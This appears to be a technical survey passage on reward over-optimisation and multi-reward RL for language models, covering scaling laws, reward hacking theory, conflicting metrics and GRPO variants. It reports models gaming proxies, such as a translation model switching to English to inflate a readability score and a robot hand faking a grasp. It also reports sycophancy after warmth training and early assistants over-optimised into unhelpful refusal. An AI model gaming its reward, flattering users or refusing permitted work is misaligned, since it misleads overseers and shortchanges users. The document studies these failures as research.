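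They measured optimisation by how far the model had moved from its starting point, using $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-n sampling no estimate is necessary, since the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing the best of 2,048 responses gives 6.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural), so $d$ is about 2.6. The average gold score, relative to the starting model, followed two different curves:

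$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, halfway to the point where the gain returns to zero. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$ and returns to zero at $d = 10$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, so its peak is about 37% of the way to that point. The same constants would put this peak at an unrealistically large distance of about 8,100, so the table uses β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning. All the values are illustrative.

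| $d$ | KL (nats) | Best-of-n gain (α = 1, β = 0.1) | RL gain (α = 1, β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 | 0.1 |

Most of these distances are impractical to reach with best-of-n, because $d = 5$ would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. The largest n that Gao and colleagues used was 60,000, which corresponds to a $d$ of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula using data only up to n = 1,000, so that run tested whether it held beyond that range. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably does not describe the very start of training.

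Larger proxy reward models had a lower β, so over-optimisation set in more slowly. More comparison data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance, regardless of size. Training on the same data four times did not improve the gold score, whereas four times as much new data improved it substantially. Increasing the size of the language model itself made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

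Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given KL value does not imply the same risk under both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

The most important result for standard practice is that, in these experiments, the KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. A developer could have got the same quality by dropping the penalty and stopping sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Another limitation is that the gold model belongs to the same family as the proxies and may share some of their errors. The experiments also leave out any mismatch between labels and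 what people want.

### Later tests of the curves

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, even though they need no separate reward model. The researchers replaced the gold score with the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to those in the dataset. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, which has the same shape as Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The rise-and-fall pattern therefore looks more reliable than the exact logarithmic form.

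Correcting for length in the training objective didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. This suggests that length is only one of the features a model can exploit. Smaller models and models with a tighter KL limit relied more on simple features such as length.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons, a question Gao's team had left open. Their gold model was far larger, with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each to choose among up to 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts. The peak gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

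Such growth is extremely slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%. For the smallest proxy, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ was more clearly the better fit when the labels had no noise. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ is clearly inconsistent with the data.

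Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple selection problem. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of $m$ responses is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. A divergence budget of $K$ nats allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ responses. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and they provide no basis for choosing among any others. If $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed

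$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A developer with ten times as many comparisons can therefore usefully allow only about 2.3 nats more divergence, since $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. Under the model, the qualities of different responses are independent, so learning about one response reveals nothing about a similar one. That assumption is unrealistic for a neural network, which makes the good fit a little surprising. The experiments reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training one, and no human rated the results.

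### Hackable rewards

All these experiments leave open whether a better-designed proxy could be safe under any amount of optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this is almost never possible. In their terms, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to its responses. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

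$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) < J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected values of the two rewards. In other words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises one and lowers the other.

Even a proxy that ranks every single response correctly can belong to a hackable pair. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Proxy reward | User's reward |
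|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

Both rewards rank C first, B second and A last, but the proxy greatly overrates B. A model that gives A half the time and C half the time averages 5 on both rewards. If training changes it to give B every time, the proxy average rises to 9 and the user's average falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when a policy can assign any probabilities to its actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. A constant reward is useless for training, so in practice an unhackable proxy would have to match the user's reward except in scale and zero point. Narrowing the proxy to some of what users care about usually doesn't make it unhackable.

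The result shows only that a harmful change exists, and training may never make that change. In the example, a model trained long enough on the proxy would always give C, which is also best for the user. Guarantees become possible when they cover fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* considers just the starting policy and the policy that is optimal for a corrected proxy, and gives conditions under which the pair of rewards is not hackable between those two policies. That would be enough for a developer who only wants to know that fine-tuning has not made the model worse.

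Geometry helps to explain why quality often rises before it falls. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, as Aouad and colleagues summarise it, Karwowski and colleagues represent each policy as a point in a many-sided solid, according to how often it visits each situation and takes each action. For a model with three possible responses, this solid is a triangle of probabilities. Suppose these responses score 0, 5 and 6 on the proxy and 0, 6 and 4 on the user's reward. A model that starts with equal probabilities has an average user's reward of 3.3. The steepest path for the proxy first removes the worthless response, which raises the user's average to 4.9. The path has then reached an edge of the triangle, where the proxy can rise only if the model replaces the response worth 6 to the user with the one worth 4, so the user's average drops to 4.

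The fall can be sudden. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), cited by Gao and colleagues, studied misspecified rewards in a range of reinforcement learning environments. In some of them they found phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in behaviour as agents become more capable. Those environments were control problems and games, not language tasks, and the curves Gao's team measured are smooth, with no such jump. Still, a smooth curve fitted to weaker models is poor evidence that a stronger model will follow it.

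### Limiting over-optimisation

The KL penalty remains the usual protection, but how well it works depends on how large the reward model's rare errors can be. Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad response once in a million samples, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. If training raises the probability of this response to 1%, the average reward rises by 10 points, while the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. With a penalty of 0.1 points per nat, that subtracts less than 0.01 points. Giving the bad response every time would add 1,000 points to the reward and incur a penalty of only 1.4. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with the same variance, a divergence of 0.08 nats could add at most 0.4 points through them. Kwa and colleagues generalised this argument in 2024. They showed that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are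 rare but much more likely than under a normal distribution, a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and be no more useful than the starting model.

A different measure of distance deals better with such cases. The χ² divergence averages the squared relative change in each response's probability, and for the shift to 1% it is about 100, more than a thousand times the KL value. It also leads to a guarantee. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses, and let $r$ be their correlation there. If $r$ is positive, then for any fine-tuned model

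$$\text{average user's reward} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{average proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

With $r = 0.6$, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.21, the user's reward must have risen by at least 0.2. If χ² is 4, the bound is −1 and no longer guarantees an improvement. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) develop this approach in *Correlated Proxies*, where they define reward hacking as the breakdown of a correlation that held under the starting policy. The guarantee is weak for a poor proxy. At $r = 0.3$, roughly the level Böhm and colleagues found for ROUGE, the proxy gain must be at least 95% of the largest gain possible at that distance for the bound to be positive. A developer also needs human ratings to estimate $r$, and rare responses make χ² hard to estimate from samples.

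Another option is constrained optimisation, in which the developer sets a threshold for the reward instead of maximising it, and training automatically adjusts a penalty to keep the score from exceeding that threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues applied this to reward models in 2023, placing the threshold where further increases no longer improve the output. With a length reward, for example, training could encourage longer answers only up to a useful length. Finding the threshold requires an independent measure of quality, and if that measure is another reward model, it has errors of its own.

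Developers can also combine several reward models, which helps when their errors differ, or collect new comparisons as the model changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of new comparisons. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one, the predicted gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k.$$

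With α = 1, β = 0.4 and $d = 5$, four stages would raise the gain from 1.8 to 4.6. This estimate is surely optimistic, because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. The formula must also fail when the stages become very short. New comparisons also cannot remove errors that the labellers themselves make. In an early experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, people were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, but the hand learned to stay where it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The labellers approved this behaviour, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded it too.

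## How training on one reward lowers scores on others

A developer usually discovers over-optimisation by checking a score that training did not use, as when Paulus and colleagues asked people about readability after training on ROUGE. Such a score can fall for three reasons. The two rewards may rank the same outputs in opposite orders, in which case someone has to choose between them. The model may lack the output length or capacity to do well on both, and a larger model may help if the problem is capacity. Or the training reward may leave out a quality, which then drifts because training does not constrain it. Adding a reward for that quality can protect it.

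### Rewards that disagree

BLEU mostly measures precision and ROUGE mostly measures recall, so, as Rame and colleagues note, shorter descriptions can raise BLEU and lower ROUGE. Suppose an image caption has $c$ words, of which $m$ match the reference, and the model could add another word with probability $p$ of matching. Adding it changes expected precision from $m/c$ to $(m+p)/(c+1)$, which is higher only if $p > m/c$, but raises expected recall whenever $p > 0$. If six words of a ten-word caption match a ten-word reference, adding a word with a 40% chance of matching lowers expected precision from 0.60 to 0.58 and raises expected recall from 0.60 to 0.64. Training on recall therefore teaches the model to include words that training on precision would teach it to omit.

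A copy of the reference caption would still get the highest possible score on both rewards. The rewards conflict only because the model has to generate its caption without access to the reference.

Rame and colleagues saw losses of this kind in a captioning network already tuned for CIDEr. Further training on BLEU-1, which counts single words, lowered its score on ROUGE or BLEU-4. A likely cause of the BLEU-4 loss is that BLEU-1 ignores word order. The difference between precision and recall can't explain that loss, because BLEU-1 and BLEU-4 both measure precision.

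The largest drop comes from machine translation. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained translation models on BLEURT, a neural metric fitted to human ratings. At each step, the model produced ten candidate translations, and training widened the gap between the model's own scores for the candidates that BLEURT rated best and worst. For comparison, they trained other models in the same way on a smoothed version of BLEU.

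| Into English from | BLEU before | BLEU after BLEU training | BLEU after BLEURT training | BLEURT before | BLEURT after BLEU training | BLEURT after BLEURT training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

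Training on BLEURT lowered the BLEU score for Japanese by eight points. It raised BLEURT by only about a tenth of the standard deviation of scores for the original models' translations, which was 0.48. This was a 31% gain, but the percentage means little because BLEURT has no natural zero. The new Japanese translations differed from the old ones by 12 tokens on average, in sentences of about 26 words, compared with fewer than 5 tokens for German. That much rewording can lower BLEU even if the meaning stays the same.

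Crowd workers saw little difference between translations from the BLEURT-trained and original Japanese models. Three workers voted on each pair, mostly by checking the translations against the reference. The BLEURT-trained model won on adequacy in 26% of pairs and lost in 29%. It won 24% to 22% on fluency and 22% to 20% on coverage, which is whether the translation includes all of the meaning. The rest were ties.

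Shu and colleagues see a clear sign of better coverage in the combined results for German, Russian and Japanese, where the BLEURT-trained models won 23% to 17%. But with at most 150 pairs, that is about 35 wins to 26 losses, and chance could easily produce such a gap. The BLEU-trained models also had a bigger lead over the originals on adequacy, 26% to 16%. The ratings therefore don't establish that BLEURT was the better reward, but they do show that a large fall in another metric doesn't necessarily mean a worse model, since that metric is also only a proxy.

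### Limited length and capacity

Training on one reward can lower scores on another even when the two don't conflict. In visual grounding, a model receives an image and a phrase and has to draw a box around the object the phrase describes. Rame and colleagues used accuracy on small, medium and large objects as separate rewards, counting a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. A perfect model would get full marks on all three rewards, but training on small objects made their model worse on large ones, and training on all sizes together barely changed its accuracy.

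After training on a reward for small objects, the model lost some of its skill with large ones. A capacity limit could explain this, but so could the reward, which didn't penalize that loss.

Conflicts caused by length limits are easier to identify. If a summary can have only 48 tokens, covering more details leaves less room to explain them, even if readers want both. Raising the limit would ease the conflict without changing the model or the rewards.

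### Qualities that the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a reward that omits some of what a person cares about. It describes the world by $L$ attributes, each with a minimum value, and the person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$, which might represent limited money or attention, becomes harder to satisfy as any attribute rises, so more of one eventually means less of another. The machine maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

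Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts, and score higher. This may be harmless if the minimum is acceptable. A second theorem gives two conditions under which utility is certain to fall below any chosen level. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Roughly, these conditions hold when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit for the resources it uses. The result applies to any optimisation algorithm that eventually maximises the proxy.

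Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, none can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
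|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility first rises to its highest possible value and then falls below where it began.

A language model fits these assumptions only partly. A length limit is a real resource constraint, but a newly fine-tuned model rarely uses its resources perfectly, so several qualities can improve together for a while. Fine-tuning also stops long before the reward is maximised, and people don't want unlimited amounts of some qualities, such as formality. In the theory, any attribute can be exchanged for any other, but qualities of text are more closely linked. For example, a summary can match many of a reference's words with bad grammar, but not if it is off topic.

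An experiment on news summaries fits this last point. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) scored summaries by whether a question-answering model could use them to answer questions. They made each question by hiding a name or other named entity in a sentence, which the model had to recover from the summary. One score measured the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and another measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. They then trained one summariser with ROUGE-L as the reward and another with an equal mixture of ROUGE-L and the two question-answering scores. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

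| Reward | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-2 | Answer overlap | Answer probability | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 37.44 | 17.78 | 14.91 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 16.30 | 13.64 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Equal mixture | 38.33 | 18.06 | 16.06 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |

Training on ROUGE-L lowered the two question-answering scores and ROUGE-2, a metric from the same family. Readability fell almost to the bottom of the scale, while relevance, which ROUGE partly measures, fell only slightly. Summaries often began sensibly but later became meaningless. Training on the mixture of rewards raised ROUGE-L and both question-answering scores, so those rewards were not in direct conflict, though readability still fell. The comparison may overstate the damage from ROUGE-L because half of the mixture run's training objective was supervised, while the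 ROUGE-L run appears to have followed an earlier recipe that gave the supervised term almost no influence.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the machine keep all omitted attributes constant, so that a suitable proxy can rise only when utility does. The KL penalty is a crude version of this, since it discourages every change in the model's behaviour, whether or not the change matters. The second is for a person to revise the proxy as optimisation proceeds, always including the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, these are initially revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes reach 5, none is worth more than the others, and the person should stop the machine.

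### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Learned rewards have caused similar problems since the first chat assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early models that rarely gave harmful answers, even when provoked, but were not very useful. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The models learned what to avoid from the harmlessness data, which contained no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, so at least some of the apparent conflict came from the choice of data.

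*Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that models trained only on helpfulness data were significantly less harmless than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. This comparison does not show whether helpfulness training made models more harmful or merely failed to make them safer.

Helpfulness and harmlessness unavoidably conflict for some pairs of responses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer, where the more complete answer is both more helpful and more harmful. This conflict is specific to the two answers being compared. A third answer that declines and asks what is going on might be a reasonable compromise, but a reward model can score it accurately only if the comparison data included such answers.

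In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for the conflict in reward models themselves. They trained 54 small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. On an easy set of ordinary instructions, the models trained only on helpfulness preferred the better response 87% of the time, and those trained only on harmlessness did so 18% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the harmlessness models tended to prefer the worse response.

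The ranking reversed on trickier comparisons, where a polished answer fails to follow the instruction. On one such set, the harmless-only models were right 74% of the time and the helpful-only models 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deceptive answers. A simpler explanation is that these models give lower scores to anything that looks helpful, which happens to be correct when an answer only looks helpful.

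Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data hurt harmlessness more than helpfulness. Averaged over 17 helpfulness tasks, the mixed models were right 50.3% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the helpful-only models. On a set of dangerous requests, the harmless-only models were right 96% of the time. The mixed models made only 43% of the correct choices that at least one of the specialised models had made on those requests. The larger loss in harmlessness may partly reflect how much of each kind of data the mixture contained.

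The researchers also identified the 10% of neurons in the networks with the highest average activation for each goal. Nearly half were the same for both goals, compared with about a tenth expected by chance. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from a helpful-only model into a mixed one shifted the mixed model's behaviour in one direction, and copying it from a harmless-only model shifted it in the other. This supports the idea that the two goals compete for limited capacity. If that is the main cause, the interference should shrink in much larger models. The study tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a language model trained on them would behave.

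### Warmth and accuracy

A quality can also drift without competition for resources. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content and its accuracy unchanged. They then trained the models to imitate the results through supervised fine-tuning, which gave the models no reward to exploit.

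The warm models made more mistakes on factual questions than the original models, whose error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase on these plain questions was 7.4 points, which is lower than the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

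Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 7.0 points. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop for the smallest model, and refused harmful requests at similar rates. In the most important test, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Error rates then changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning in general did not explain the effect. Instructing models to be warm, without fine-tuning them, also caused losses, but these were smaller and less consistent.

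These controls make a lack of capacity an unlikely explanation, since the models could still answer well in other settings. The researchers suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, where people soften hard truths to spare someone's feelings. A model that learned from such text may associate warmth with agreement, so that strengthening one also strengthens the other. This mechanism differs from the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory. A longer answer or a bigger network wouldn't necessarily remove it, and the largest models in the study were affected too.

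### Telling a real conflict from an under-trained model

The associations a model learns from one reward can also raise its score on another. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator separately on two reward models for aesthetic quality, called ava and cafe. They generated one set of 10,000 images and, for each reward model, trained on the half that it scored higher. Training on ava also raised the cafe score, but the model trained on cafe did poorly on ava. Similarly, in the translation results, training on BLEU raised BLEURT for three of the four languages, while training on BLEURT lowered BLEU for three of them.

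Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two rewards, which are the directions in parameter space that raise each reward fastest. A small step of size η along $g_1$ changes the second reward by about $\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$. A step of the same size along $g_2$ changes the first reward by about the same amount, so with plain gradient steps from the same model, training on either reward initially has the same effect on the other. If the effects are unequal, the difference must come from later in training or from differences between the runs.

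Training on one reward can lower a second even when a different update would raise both. Suppose the gradients of the two rewards have length 1 and are 120° apart. A unit step along $g_1$ lowers the second reward by 0.5, but a unit step in the direction halfway between the gradients raises both rewards by 0.5. Some direction raises both unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero, so a model whose ROUGE score falls when it is trained on BLEU may still be able to improve considerably on both.

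The most direct way to test whether the drop in one score was inevitable is to train on both rewards from the same starting point. If both rise, as ROUGE-L and the question-answering scores did for Scialom and colleagues, the drop was avoidable. Failure is weaker evidence, because a better algorithm, more data or a longer run might have succeeded. This doubt applies to the visual grounding result, where joint training achieved little.

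A developer can also check whether two rewards conflict, with less compute, by sampling many responses to each prompt and looking for ones that beat the model's average on both. If these are common, the model only needs to produce them more often. If they are rare, the rewards may conflict, or the model may not yet be able to write such responses. Repeating the test with a larger model or a looser length limit helps to separate these explanations, because such responses should become more common if capacity or length was the problem, but not if the rewards contradict each other.

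## Training on a weighted sum of rewards

PPO and GRPO accept only one number per response, so a developer who wants to train on several rewards has to combine them first. The usual method, linear scalarisation, is to fix the coefficients μ before training and use the weighted sum of the rewards as the reward. Training then proceeds as with a single reward and produces one model with one balance between the rewards. To get a different balance, the developer changes the coefficients and trains again from the same starting model.

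Covering every combination of coefficients that sum to 1, in steps of 0.1, takes 11 training runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four. A coarser grid needs fewer runs, but then many users get a model that doesn't match their priorities. The developer also has to choose the grid before anyone has used the model. This is hard because nobody can tell from a coefficient of 0.3 on brevity how long the answers will be. If users later ask for a quality that none of the rewards covers, the developer has to repeat every run.

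### Balances that no coefficients select

Even an infinitely fine grid can miss some good responses. Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt, and $\mu_1$ is the coefficient on the first reward.

| Response | First reward | Second reward | Sum at $\mu_1$ = 0.3 | Sum at $\mu_1$ = 0.5 | Sum at $\mu_1$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 6 | 7.6 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 7.6 | 6 | 4.4 |
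| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, since each is worse than C on one reward. But the weighted sum is $2 + 8\mu_1$ for A and $10 - 8\mu_1$ for B, and the larger of these is always at least 6, while C always gets 5, so no coefficients make C the best response. If we did eleven runs, raising $\mu_1$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, B would have the highest weighted sum in the first five and A in the last five, with a tie in the middle run.

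Das and Dennis gave a geometric explanation in a 1997 paper on optimisation with several criteria. The coefficients fix the slope of a straight line, and maximising the sum moves this line outwards until it touches the last attainable point, which is never inside a dent in the front. They also explained why evenly spaced coefficients often give very unevenly spaced results, even on a front with no dents. A regular grid of coefficients can therefore produce several nearly identical models and leave a wide gap elsewhere on the front.

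But a language model samples its responses at random, so it can give A half the time and B the other half. It then averages 6 on both rewards, which beats C. The average rewards of a mixture of two distributions lie on the straight line between the averages of the two distributions. If the model can assign any probabilities to its responses, the front of *average* rewards is therefore convex, and C is not on it. A limit on the KL divergence doesn't change this, because a mixture of two distributions within the limit is also within it.

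That is a good reason to ignore the unreachable points if only averages matter. But half of the users get A and half get B, and a user who judges a response by the lower of its two scores would value C at 5 and A or B at 2.

The even mixture is also hard to obtain on purpose. At $\mu_1 = 0.5$, every mixture of A and B has the same weighted sum, and at 0.51 the best policy always gives A. A KL penalty makes the switch more gradual. If the three responses start out equally likely and β = 1, the exact solution at $\mu_1 = 0.5$ gives A and B 42% each and C 16%. No choice of coefficients raises C's probability above its initial one third.

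A real network can't produce every distribution over responses, and average reward is linear in the response probabilities but not in the parameters that determine them. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues for this reason that fixed coefficients still miss useful trade-offs in language models. This claim is compatible with the convexity argument, which concerns all possible distributions rather than those a particular network can represent. Neither argument shows how far the frontier of achievable rewards curves inward in practice.

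### When one reward drowns out another

Coefficients also don't reflect each reward's relative influence unless the rewards vary by similar amounts. Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a maths problem, and the developer gives equal coefficients to correctness, scored 0 or 1, and brevity, scored from 0 to 10. A short wrong answer can then receive a higher total reward than a long correct one.

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage if each reward is standardised first |
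|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.36 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.52 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.73 | −0.21 |

(The standard deviations here are calculated by dividing by the number of answers, not by that number minus one.) Training on the sum makes both correct answers less likely and both wrong ones more likely. The developer could prevent this by giving correctness a coefficient above 7/8. But that threshold depends on how much the brevity scores vary, which differs between prompts and changes during training.

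Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show how strongly variance matters. When rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and the GRPO advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has almost no influence. MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding:

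$$A_g = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i(y_g) - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}.$$

Both correlations are then 0.71, and multiplying a reward by 10 changes nothing. In the table, the shorter correct answer now has the highest advantage, but the longer correct answer still has a negative advantage and the shortest wrong answer still has a positive one. Standardising gives the rewards equal influence, which doesn't suit a user who cares more about correctness.

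Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on English-to-Japanese translation, using BLEURT and a Japanese readability score as the two rewards. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the starting model.

| Model | BLEURT: start | GRPO | MO-GRPO | Readability: start | GRPO | MO-GRPO | Win rate: GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 66.0% | 76.8% |
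| Qwen | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 35.6% | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered BLEURT every time. The Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English, which the readability score rewarded. Similarly, when translating into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

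Two further tests suggest that standardising within each group isn't essential. Adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language cut GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% and raised its win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO with the same penalty. Much of the damage therefore came from a loophole in the readability score, which GRPO training favoured because it varied more. In the Japanese task, standardising with a fixed mean and standard deviation estimated beforehand also prevented the problem.

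Some of the other results are hard to interpret. Qwen had a win rate of 88.8% even though both rewards barely changed, and no people rated the translations. In a test on general instructions, where a reward model favoured long answers and a second reward favoured the reference length, MO-GRPO left both scores close to where they started. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome for conflicting rewards, but the scores would also have stayed about the same if the model had learned nothing.

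In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) standardise each reward separately in the same way, then standardise the combined advantages across the whole training batch. They argue that GRPO discards information. With two answers and two pass/fail rewards, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Separate standardisation gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so an answer that passes both tests produces a stronger update than one that passes only one.

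GDPO achieved up to 6.3% higher accuracy than GRPO on AIME, a school mathematics competition, with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and up to 2.3% higher with Qwen3-4B, while keeping more answers short. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, matched GDPO's gains in correctness on a tool-calling task, but the model trained with it failed to learn the required format.

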